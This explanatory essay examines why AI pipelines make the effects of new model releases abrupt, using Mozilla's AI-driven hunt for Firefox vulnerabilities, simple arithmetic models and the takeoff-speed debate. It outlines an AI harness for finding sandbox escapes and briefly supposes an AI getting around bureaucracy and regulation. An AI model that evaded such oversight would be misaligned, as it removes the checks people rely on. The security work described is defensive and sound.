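# How existing AI pipelines make the real-world effects of new models sudden

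## What is already in place when a new model arrives

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release new AI models every few weeks or months. To use a model, an organisation has usually had to build things around it first, such as software that sends it work and a procedure for checking its output. Building these delays the effects of a release and spreads them out over time. By 2026, many organisations had already built them for an earlier model, so they can replace that model soon after they get a new one. If the new model is much better at the job, their output can change abruptly.

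The best-documented example is Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Mozilla shipped roughly 20 to 30 security fixes for it each month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Early in 2026 its engineers had built a system that used an AI model to search the browser's code for flaws, and in the spring they switched it to a stronger model.

### Bug reports without a pipeline

Mozilla's security team looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use, and it had tried language models on its code before 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026), by the engineers Brian Grinstead, Christian Holler and Frederik Braun, describes early audits in which models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and reported what looked wrong. The results showed some promise, but the audits remained experiments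 because too many of the reports were false, and a false report takes far more work to refute than to produce.

In late 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a harder test of their models' security skills because Claude Opus 4.5 had come close to solving all of CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the researchers then asked the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It reproduced a high percentage, but some of them may have been in its training data. So the researchers had it search the current version of the browser, where any flaw it found would be new.

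After twenty minutes the model reported a memory error in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. While the researchers were checking and filing that report, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla then told them to send everything in bulk, without checking each item. By the end the model had scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic had filed 112 reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* lists 22 CVEs (entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), with 14 high-severity bugs, plus 90 other bugs. Mozilla's engineers took the reports seriously because each came with a minimal test case, a small input that makes the browser misbehave on demand, which they could run to confirm the bug.

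Mozilla had no routine for handling reports at this rate. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Grinstead describes pulling in several engineering teams to sort through more than 100 bugs as "sort of an incident response". Most of the fixes went out with Firefox 148 on 24 February. Mozilla's first contact with a capable model therefore produced a burst of fixes through an emergency effort, which it would have had to repeat for a second burst.

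### The harness and the pipeline

Mozilla then built on its existing system for fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to try to make it crash. Fuzzing had served Firefox well for years, but its coverage is uneven because some parts of the code are harder to fuzz than others, as Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains. Expert researchers fill the gaps by reading source code and reasoning about it, but they are scarce.

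The engineers put a harness on top of the fuzzing systems. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory, retries and a rule for when to stop. In the harness's core instruction, Mozilla's engineers tell the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and ask it to find the bug and build a test case. The model can then run its test against the browser. If nothing breaks, the harness discards the idea, so no engineer has to read about it. Ben Asher and colleagues call a tool like this, which gives a model a trusted way to check its own work, a "task verifier", and they found that Claude works best when it has one. The older audits lacked this step, since the models only read code and didn't run it.

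Mozilla's engineers started by using Opus 4.6 to look for only one kind of flaw in Firefox, the sandbox escape. Firefox runs each website in a restricted process, called a sandbox, so that a malicious page cannot reach the rest of the computer, and a sandbox escape lets an attacker get out. They told the model, through the harness, to assume that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process. The model could also rewrite Firefox's code there, as long as the changed code ran only in that process. At first the engineers watched each run in a terminal and adjusted the prompts and the logic. Once that worked well, they spread the job over many temporary virtual machines, each of which searched for bugs in one target file and wrote its findings to shared storage.

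That gave Mozilla a stream of candidate bugs, which it still had to process. A pipeline is a harness joined to an organisation's own process for choosing the work, checking the results and using them. Mozilla uses human judgement and automated signals to choose which Firefox files and functions to search. Staff and software then compare each finding with known issues to remove duplicates, enter it in the bug tracker, rate its urgency, and see a patch through review, testing and release. Getting this to run took a lot of trial and error, and the people who built it worked closely with the engineers handling the incoming bugs.

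The pipeline was already finding vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) credits the team's own work with "dozens of additional vulnerabilities" beyond those Anthropic had reported.

### Replacing the model

Then Anthropic gave Mozilla an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it was not releasing to the public. According to the trade news site PPC Land, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and opened it to selected companies and open-source maintainers for defensive work. Mozilla replaced the model in its pipeline and left the rest essentially unchanged. Firefox 150 came out on 21 April with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla credits to Mythos Preview.

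Mozilla's chart of fixes puts that release in context. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that takes its title from Mozilla's, lists the chart's value for every month.

| Month | Security fixes shipped | Use of AI models in the search |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, average month | 21.5 (lowest 17, highest 31) | Small experiments |
| January 2026 | 25 | Small experiments |
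| February 2026 | 61 | Anthropic searches with Opus 4.6 and sends reports |
| March 2026 | 76 | Mozilla runs its own harness with Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | 423 | Mozilla runs its pipeline with Mythos Preview and other models |

The twelve months of 2025 add up to 258 fixes, so Mozilla shipped far more in April alone than in the whole previous year.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs credited to Mythos Preview as high severity, which means that ordinary behaviour such as opening a web page can trigger them. Another 80 were moderate, which means they would have been rated high if they didn't require the victim to do something unusual first. The last 11 were low, meaning annoying but harmless. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash it sees and seldom builds an exploit (working code or input that makes use of the vulnerability) to check, so a high rating does not mean that anybody had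 one. An attacker would usually have to chain several flaws together to take over the browser.

The dozen bug reports that Mozilla made public from its work with Mythos Preview and other models include a 15-year-old bug in the element that labels groups of form fields and a 20-year-old bug in XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Fuzzers had missed another bug for years, though a tiny test page could trigger it by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table, which overflowed a counter that could not hold a larger number. The models also failed in some places. Outside researchers had earlier escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, and Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser. The harness logs contained many similar attempts by the models, which the freeze had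 stopped.

The other 152 fixes in April had several origins. Outsiders reported 41 of the bugs. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, and its engineers split them roughly into thirds: bugs that the pipeline found with Mythos Preview but that Mozilla fixed in releases other than Firefox 150, bugs that the pipeline found with other models, and bugs from other techniques such as fuzzing. At about 37 for each third, Mythos Preview gets credit for some 308 of the 423 fixes, or 73 per cent. Taking away everything the pipeline found leaves about 78, still more than three times an average month of 2025. (Credit of this kind records which model was running when a bug turned up, and leaves open how many of the same bugs Opus 4.6 would have found with more time and computing power.)

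Public vulnerability counts can be misleading in such cases. In Firefox 150, Mozilla bundled 316 internally found bugs, including the 271, under just three CVEs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. A graph of Firefox's CVEs across 2026 would therefore miss most of the April jump and then show a later one caused partly by the new way of counting. Mozilla did keep fixing many bugs. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counted 167 security patches in Firefox 159 in late October, several times what Mozilla used to ship in a month.

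### What the swap cost, and what it rested on

Grinstead, Holler and Braun write that, for a team with a complete pipeline, it is "trivial to swap in different models" as new ones come out. They also report that a better model improves every part of the pipeline at once by finding more potential bugs, writing better test cases for them, and explaining more clearly what is wrong and why it matters. A clear explanation saves time for the engineer who has to write the patch.

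"Trivial" is the builders' judgement of the technical step of replacing one model with another, not a measured time. Mozilla's engineers give no date for the swap, so the two weeks between Anthropic's announcement and the release of Firefox 150 are weak evidence of how long it took. Still, the judgement is consistent with Mozilla's use of other models. In April the pipeline was producing fixes from several models at once, and Mozilla has since worked with another developer's model. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from November, attributes 81 Firefox bugs since April to OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber.

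Mozilla's engineers also write that while harnesses may be reusable from one project to the next, the pipeline is "inherently project-specific", because it reflects one organisation's code, tools and working procedures. Another browser maker could quickly copy Mozilla's prompts, but not the rules by which Firefox engineers decide what counts as a duplicate or which team should fix what. Mozilla could swap in a new model easily because it had already done months of work that each organisation has to do for itself. An organisation that has not done this work gets no comparable jump when a better model comes out. Mozilla therefore advises other software projects to start now with the models they can already get, partly so that they are ready for the next ones.

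Usually, a new technology arrives first, and people then spend years building tools for it, training staff and rearranging their work around it. Fuzzing, for example, is useful only to a team that has machines to run it on, tools that detect when a program misbehaves, and people to sort the crashes. Mozilla compares the arrival of AI-assisted bug hunting to the early days of fuzzing, because in both cases a new method exposed many old bugs that nobody had been able to find before. The comparison holds less well for speed. The AI harness could use the machines already set up for fuzzing, and Mozilla went from emergency triage in February to hundreds of fixes in April.

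An organisation's adoption lag is the time between a model's release and the organisation's use of it at full scale. This usually includes the time needed to get access, build the harness, connect it to existing procedures, and learn how far to trust the results. Mozilla had already done most of this when it received Mythos Preview, though it could use the model only because Anthropic had chosen to provide it. Shipping fixes also still required people, more than 100 of whom contributed code to the effort. By November, 何 reports, the Firefox team was spending 27 per cent of its engineering effort on security fixes, against about 10 per cent a year earlier. The general question is which parts of the delay between a model's release and its effects disappear when the pipeline is already in place.

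### Ability and effects

A jump in a model's ability is different from a jump in its effects. Ability is what the model can do under given test conditions, and effects are what changes in the world because people use it. The Firefox numbers measure effects. Fixes rose by a factor of five and a half between March and April, but this does not show that Mythos Preview is five and a half times as good as Opus 4.6 at anything.

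AI ability and its real-world effects can also change independently. Opus 4.6 could find bugs in Firefox before Mozilla had a harness to run it in, but at that stage its findings led to fixes only when Anthropic's staff reported them to Mozilla. The same model yielded dozens more fixes once Mozilla had built a harness. When Mythos Preview came out, the best available ability rose, but nothing else changed for a project with no pipeline.

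A new model can also have a large effect without an ability that nobody had before. After the first round with Mythos Preview, Mozilla reported that the model could find every category of vulnerability that humans can find, but that it had not seen any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. If that is right, the April fixes came from a very large amount of expert-level searching. Such searching had always been possible in principle, but no organisation could afford to pay people to do it for every file in a browser. The pipeline made it possible on that scale by setting a copy of the model to work on one file after another.

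AI-written vulnerability reports also become useful only once enough of them are accurate. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit that runs security services for the web, writes that such a report to an open-source project in 2025 was quite likely to be "slop". In 2026, he says, it probably points to a real bug, even if it often gets the severity wrong. When most reports are false, a sensible maintainer ignores all of them, including the true ones. Steady improvement in a model's accuracy can therefore change almost nothing for years and then a great deal within a few months, once the bugs found are worth the time spent checking the reports.

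## Working out how large and how sudden the effect can be

A new model can greatly raise the output of an organisation that has a pipeline, as it did at Mozilla, and change nothing for an organisation without one. Four calculations help explain why. Their numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real model or organisation.

### Steps, lags and the ready share

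If the best models improve by g points a month on some test, and a new model comes out every m months, each release is a step of g × m points. If g is 1 and m is 3, users get the improvement three points at a time.

Few organisations switch on the day of release. Suppose they switch at an even pace over the following year. Each step in ability then becomes a gradual rise of a quarter of a point a month. A new model arrives every three months, so four of these rises overlap at any moment, and together they raise the average ability in use by one point a month. The average trails about six points behind the newest model, but it rises as smoothly as if models improved a little every day.

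But some organisations can switch at once. The ready share, r, is the fraction of the relevant work already running through pipelines that can take a new model immediately. On release day, r × g × m points of the effect arrive, and the rest is spread over the year.

| Rise in average ability in use (g = 1, m = 3) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| At once, on release | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
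| Each month, from slower adopters | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Total in a month with a release | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Total in a month without one | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

The average gains 12 points a year in both cases. With a ready share of 0.1, the gain in a release month is only a third larger than in other months, a difference that noisy data would easily hide. With a ready share of 0.6, it is five and a half times as large. The suddenness here depends on how much of the work has no lag, and hardly at all on how long the lag is for the rest. If the slower organisations took two years to switch instead of one, they would be further behind, but the growth would be just as uneven.

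The ready share, r, is a share of work, so it can differ greatly from the share of organisations that have a pipeline. Suppose ten large firms do 60 per cent of the work in a field and a thousand small ones do the rest. If only the large firms have pipelines, r can be 0.6 even though they make up about one firm in a hundred. The ready share also depends on which work is counted. It was close to 1 for the AI search of Firefox's code in April 2026, because Mozilla ran that search through its own pipeline, but it must have been much lower across all the world's software.

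### Gains that multiply

When a job has several stages, a modest improvement at each one can make a large difference to the final result. Suppose a model has to spot a flaw, write a test case that triggers it, and explain it well enough for an engineer to write the patch. If the model succeeds 40 per cent of the time at each stage, it completes all three for 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 of the flaws, or about 6 in 100. A new model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time at each stage completes all three for 0.343 of the flaws, or about 34 in 100. Its success rate is 1.75 times as high at each stage and 5.4 times as high for the whole job. These numbers are invented, and their resemblance to the real rise in Firefox's fixes is a coincidence. With five stages, the same improvement at each stage would make the overall success rate about 16 times as high.

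This assumes that failures at different stages are independent. If the model fails on the same hard bugs at every stage, the old model completes 40 per cent of the cases and the new one 70 per cent, so the completion rate for the whole job rises by a factor of only 1.75. Real pipelines probably fall between these two extremes.

Retries also shrink the factor. If each model gets three independent attempts at every stage, with a dependable check on whether an attempt worked, the success rate per stage rises to 0.784 for the old model and 0.973 for the new one. The old model then completes 48 per cent of the cases and the new one 92 per cent, so the factor is 1.9. A good harness therefore raises the output of both models but reduces the jump when one replaces the other. Human help has the same effect. If engineers write all the test cases, the new model can improve only two stages, and the factor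 without retries falls from 5.4 to 3.1.

### A threshold for usefulness

Suppose that a true bug report is worth 20 hours of work to a security team, and that checking any report, true or false, takes 4 hours. If a fraction p of the reports are true, each report yields a net gain of 20p − 4 hours on average. The system is worth using only when more than 20 per cent of its reports are true.

When the model's accuracy is 19 per cent, the team loses a little time on every report, so it leaves the system switched off. At 25 per cent it gains an hour per report, so it switches the system on. If it then takes 1,000 reports, a rise of six percentage points in accuracy has increased the number of real bugs it finds with the system from zero to 250.

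The number of bugs fixed jumps at the threshold, but the team's net saving in hours rises gradually. Just above the threshold the net saving is close to zero, because the team spends nearly as many hours on checking as it saves. At 25 per cent the 1,000 reports save a net 1,000 hours, and at 40 per cent they save 4,000.

A harness can lower the threshold by running each test case automatically. If this cuts the checking time to one hour, the system is worth using once 5 per cent of the reports are true, so a weaker model is good enough. Thresholds also vary between teams, because teams differ in what a bug is worth to them and how long they take to check a report. If many teams have similar thresholds, one release can push them all past the threshold on the same day. Otherwise, they start using AI at different times and the total effect rises gradually.

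### A slow stage caps the total

Suppose a pipeline confirms 100 bugs a month and the team's engineers can patch up to 150. A new model then raises the number confirmed to 500. The team can still patch only 150, so the number of bugs found rises fivefold while the number fixed rises by 50%. The other 350 join the queue each month, and a model that confirmed even more bugs would make the queue grow faster without increasing the number fixed.

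A team can raise such a limit by moving people from other work, as Mozilla did, but only so far, and that leaves fewer people for the other work.

The table combines the four calculations for a field in which every organisation starts with the same output for the same amount of work, and the ready ones swap in the model with the 5.4-fold gain. It gives the field's output straight after the swap as a multiple of its output before.

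| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on later stages | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Later stages can handle 1.5 times the old volume | 1.05 | 1.3 |

The same release produces anything from an unmistakable jump to a rise of 5 per cent that nobody would notice.

### What release timing changes

If developers release often, each step is small. With g at 1 point per month and a ready share of 0.6, each monthly release passes 0.6 points through to users at once, each quarterly release passes 1.8, and each release after a nine-month gap passes 5.4. Users gain the same amount per year in all three cases.

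Withholding a model makes the next step larger if the developer keeps improving its models in the meantime and then releases the newest one. If it waits nine months but releases the model it had finished after three, the step is still three points and just comes later. A rival's release during the wait makes the step smaller, because users compare a new model with the best one they already have.

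The ready share may also grow during the wait, since organisations can keep building pipelines around the older models. Suppose it is 0.3 after three months and 0.6 after nine. A release after three months would pass 0.9 points through at once, while a release after nine would pass 5.4, so tripling the wait multiplies the immediate effect by six. A larger step is also more likely to push many teams past their thresholds at the same time. A developer may have good reasons to hold a model back, but it should expect a bigger jump when it releases it.

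### How large the steps are

The theoretical debate about sudden and gradual effects developed around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Much of it also applies to ordinary model releases, because the disagreements are about how large the steps are, how fast they spread and what slows them down. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* treats the speed of takeoff as two separate quantities. "Capabilities takeoff" is the pace at which AI systems get better in the period around AGI, and "impact takeoff" is the pace at which they change a given field. Davidson notes that deployment decisions and bottlenecks affect impact takeoff much more.

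*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review by the small research group AI Impacts, gives the case against expecting large steps. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the past trend, and gives its size in years of past progress. For example, computer chess jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology, and had verified around five. It was not convinced by any argument that AGI would be an exception, but considered the question open.

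This yardstick doesn't work for Firefox because monthly fixes barely changed during 2025, leaving no real trend to extrapolate. AI Impacts calls the measure unhelpful where earlier progress was flat. Its warning about narrow measures is more useful here. When Apple updates its operating system, the number of people using that version presumably jumps on the first day, while the number using any operating system does not. Similarly, the number of pipelines running a new model will jump on release day whether or not anything else has changed.

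AI Impacts also has a counterargument to the threshold calculation. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew faster than 500 metres a second, gunmakers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might leap, but the faster gun would cost so much more that neither maker nor buyer would see a leap in value. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and says it does not know how well history supports it. The argument also applies only loosely to AI models, because the developer of a general-purpose model serves thousands of tasks, each with its own threshold, and cannot aim its spending at all of them. If the new model costs a security team about as much to run as the old one did, the team keeps most of the gain.

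In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that change would be gradual. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean far faster growth than today's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section when he and Christiano argued about it in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

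Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as large an impact. Yudkowsky agrees that the slightly worse AI will come first, but not that its impact will be almost as large. He points out that the Wright brothers had prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A technology's impact can grow unevenly even when the technology improves smoothly, because equal improvements don't always add equal impact.

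The multiplication and threshold calculations support Yudkowsky on this narrow point, but they don't show that jumps are normal, because the size of a jump also depends on how far apart the releases are. If the model in the three-stage example had gone from 0.4 to 0.7 by way of 0.5 and 0.6, the share of flaws it carried through all three stages would have risen from 6 per cent to 12.5, 22 and then 34. That is steep growth, but each release at most about doubles the output, whereas going straight from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies it by five. Christiano expected AI to advance in small steps like these, with poor coding assistants followed by slightly better ones. In the chat he said that a discontinuity depends on whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be a very big deal.

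According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He and Yudkowsky were both thinking about the whole world economy over years. A jump in one browser's bug fixes within a month is compatible with either view, since thousands of such jumps at different times could add up to a smooth curve.

All four calculations treat g as a constant, so they leave out one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting sudden change, which is that AI can help improve AI. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, g grows. Yudkowsky compares the result to a nuclear chain reaction, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different outcomes. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world.

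### How fast a step spreads

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects sudden effects because companies are slow to adopt AI. His 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, describes a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company like a new employee, messages its colleagues and uses the company's software. He writes that weaker models will require "tons of schlep", or tedious work to change procedures and build infrastructure around them. The remote worker will require far less. If it arrives before companies have finished adapting to weaker models and got the full value out of them, the jump in economic value could be "somewhat discontinuous", which he calls a "sonic boom" effect.

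In terms of the first calculation, r stays low for one model after another, then rises to nearly 1 for a model that needs no pipeline. Suppose ability rises by 24 points in two years and companies absorb only 6 of them. When the drop-in worker arrives, companies can absorb the other 18 at once, on top of whatever the new model adds.

Firefox's jump was sudden because Mozilla had already done the integration work and could switch quickly. Aschenbrenner's companies can also switch quickly, but only because the new model spares them that work. These two routes partly compete, since organisations that build pipelines now get more value from today's models, which leaves less for a drop-in worker to add later. They would see smaller jumps at each release instead of one large one.

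The need for integration may not fall as abruptly as Aschenbrenner expects. Christiano's essay, written six years earlier, argues that if current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time. The ready share would then rise along with ability, and no single release would clear the whole backlog. Some integration also remains in Aschenbrenner's own description, where the agent goes through onboarding like a human employee. *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, a response to Aschenbrenner's essays, accepts that drop-in workers are possible but objects that his timeline after their arrival is "strangely slow".

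AI Impacts considered the related argument that developers can copy a finished AI system cheaply and so put huge numbers of copies to work almost at once. It replied that the same is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse, and because everybody already has a player, people adopt the new one gradually. Copying may therefore amplify an existing jump, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

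The first calculation is consistent with the conclusion, since r is never more than 1 and cannot make a step larger than g × m. The point about gradual adoption is weaker for pipelines. Someone with a decent audio player has little reason to get another. But having a slightly worse model in a pipeline can speed up adoption of a new one, because the organisation has already done most of the work needed to run it and may gain a good deal by switching.

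The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the speed of adoption more broadly. Restating their thesis in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in September 2025, they argued that a long causal chain connects AI's abilities with its effects on society, and that these effects will be slow and gradual even if abilities keep advancing rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, because their argument doesn't depend on g. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Developers first create methods and abilities, such as language models, and then turn them into products, such as AI code editors. The third stage is early adoption by individuals, and the last is adaptation, when organisations and laws change to suit the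 technology.

OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for nearly a year, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor hardly anyone was using them. Use went up when GPT-5 came with an automatic switcher that chose the model for the user. They take this as evidence that products matter more than abilities. It also means that users' delay in adopting the models stopped mattering as soon as OpenAI could make the switch for them.

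A pipeline has a similar effect inside one organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still be right about society as a whole, if most work has no such pipeline. The disagreement would then be about the value of r, which people can measure.

Adoption statistics and AI companies' revenue don't measure the ready share, because an organisation can pay for a model and use it every day without being able to replace it quickly. Both measures also have other flaws, which come up in an exchange with readers of AI as Normal Technology. One side warns that adoption statistics are inflated because many professions "use AI" only in the sense of having tried it for a minor part of the job. A reader who thinks the paper underestimates the speed of diffusion points to AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than almost any before it, but concedes that this measure is flawed because models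 now generate more text per query and some people pay for subscriptions they rarely use.

### What bottlenecks do to the timing

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the strongest claims about slow later stages. Their May 2025 essay in *AI as Normal Technology* is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". A year later, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they tested the idea on software engineering, where AI is most capable and regulation is light. They divide the work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the executing, but that better models alone will not be enough to automate the deciding and delivering.

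If a ten-day job takes six days of deciding and delivering and four days of execution, a model that only speeds up execution can make the whole job at most about 1.7 times as fast. Each model swap also saves less time than the last, even if each one halves the execution time. The first swap cuts the job to eight days, the second to seven, and the third to six and a half.

This weighs heavily against large jumps in finished work, as long as the outer layers stay as they are. It weighs less against jumps in what the middle layer produces, which can matter by themselves, as a confirmed vulnerability does even before it is patched. Some jobs also require little work in the outer layers. An attacker who finds a flaw, for example, doesn't need the review and release steps that Mozilla had to complete for every fix.

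Critics dispute different parts of the thesis. *AI is Not Normal Technology* largely does not dispute the timing. It grants that impacts may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers AI's ability to improve itself the decisive issue. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

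Yudkowsky also believes in the bottlenecks but draws the opposite conclusion. He told Christiano that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is of little use when design time is no longer the main obstacle to deploying it. He therefore expects bureaucracy and regulation to keep AI's effects small until some system can get around them, and the change to be abrupt when that happens. In his essay, Christiano disputes the abruptness. He argues that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will be adding only modestly to its output, so their leaving won't cause a sharp change.

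Christiano allowed for an exception. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. The same can happen on a small scale in the bug-fixing example, where 350 confirmed bugs join the queue each month and 2,100 are waiting after six months. If the team then finds a way to write, test and approve patches fast enough, it can ship the whole backlog on top of that month's 500. The number of fixes would jump that month without any new bug-finding model, because the model that found most of those bugs had been running for half a year.

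## Checking whether a software team can switch models at once

A software team can estimate its ready share, the part of its work that could switch to a better model the day it came out, by applying five checks in order to each piece of work. A piece that fails any of the first four is not ready. The fifth check is for limits on how much the team would gain from switching.

### Five checks

The team first checks whether it can change the model with a setting. In a tidy harness, the model's name is in one configuration file, and an engineer only has to edit that name. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models through a single interface, make this easier. Lisk (2026) chose OpenRouter for a student thesis on competition between models, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, partly because its users can switch models with little technical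 difficulty.

A team fails the check if its engineers have to rewrite code to switch models, for instance because the harness depends on a feature that only one developer offers. Even a small incompatibility can cause a failure. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, rejected requests that set the "temperature", a control for how random a model's output is, to anything but its default value. Software that set a different temperature got an error until somebody removed the line. A team can practice this check at any time by switching to another model and running one old task through the pipeline.

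Next, the team needs to know whether its cloud platform or coding tool will offer the new model on release day. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, decide who may host them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most closed models have a single host. Only Google hosts its Gemini models, for example. During the study period, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offered OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's Claude models, so a team that could buy only from Azure could not have switched to a new Claude model.

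Open models often have many hosts, but these differ in what they support. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, reports that only some hosts of a model support tool calling, which a harness needs for the model to run tests. A widely available model may also get little use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) gives the example of QwQ-32B, an open model with a fair number of hosts but few requests. The paper lists migration costs and the testing users have already done on a model among the factors that affect demand.

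A team fails this check if the new model isn't in its menu after the announcement, or if the request limit is too low for real work. The team can estimate its likely wait from how many days each of the last few models took to appear in its own tools.

The team also needs an automatic test suite that can accept or reject the new model. The suite needs ordinary software tests, which run the code the model writes, and past tasks with known results, which show whether the model still does the team's jobs in the team's harness. Without these, a few engineers try the new model by hand and compare impressions, and the decision can take weeks. A suite that passes every model is worse than having none, because the team switches at once and customers encounter the problems before the team does.

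The fourth check covers permissions, contracts and budget. Some security approvals apply to a supplier and carry over to its next model, while others apply to one model and lapse when the team replaces it. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of closed models often cost about the same per token as their predecessors (tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies bill usage). But if the new model uses twice as many tokens per task, a monthly budget can run out in the middle of the month. A delay in legal review seems to be the most common problem here, but a team is more likely to overlook an exhausted budget because it appears only after the switch.

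Finally, the team checks whether the engineers who review each change before it enters the product can handle more changes. If changes already wait longer for review every month, a more productive model will lengthen the queue. The team can easily see a longer queue, but reviewers may instead keep up by reading less carefully, so the team should also watch how many changes it later has to undo.

### How quickly users move

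Users who can pass the first two checks easily tend to switch quickly. Fradkin (2025) found in OpenRouter's usage data that new models gain users rapidly and level off within weeks. Fradkin, Demirer and others later tracked daily use for twenty days before and after individual releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of other developers' models hardly changed. In programming, Claude 3.7 replaced Claude 3.5 as the top model on OpenRouter, followed by Claude 4 and then 4.5, each right after its release.

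Larger customers also switched. On Azure, the share of firms using each of the two most popular models had been fairly flat, but began to drop steeply as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

A new model can also spread quickly without replacing existing ones. In late August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, and within a week it had a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic. xAI had made deals with coding tools, and the open-source coding assistant Roo Code offered the model free. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet and the other leading models continued on its earlier trend. Most of the Grok traffic therefore seems to have been additional work, perhaps work that people would not have paid for, so it is weak evidence of how fast existing pipelines switch.

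Even on OpenRouter, many users stayed with older or weaker models. Demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet came out. At the end of 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7 on the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues use, but the models used for programming, the most demanding category, averaged 0.51. Users of the same coding app also chose different models at the same time. When a tool offers a menu of models, each engineer decides when to switch, so a team can take weeks to adopt a model that was on the menu from the first day.

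On Azure, more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several sent over 90 per cent of their traffic to one of them. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that firms try out other models without relying on them. A firm that relies on one model may still be able to switch, but it has less practice than one that runs two models every day.

The OpenRouter figures are probably close to the fast end of how quickly teams switch models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and they pay partly for easy switching. The comparisons are also reliable only if nothing else important happened around the release date. Some use starts before that date, because model developers test unreleased models on OpenRouter under false names. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, first appeared there as "Optimus Alpha".

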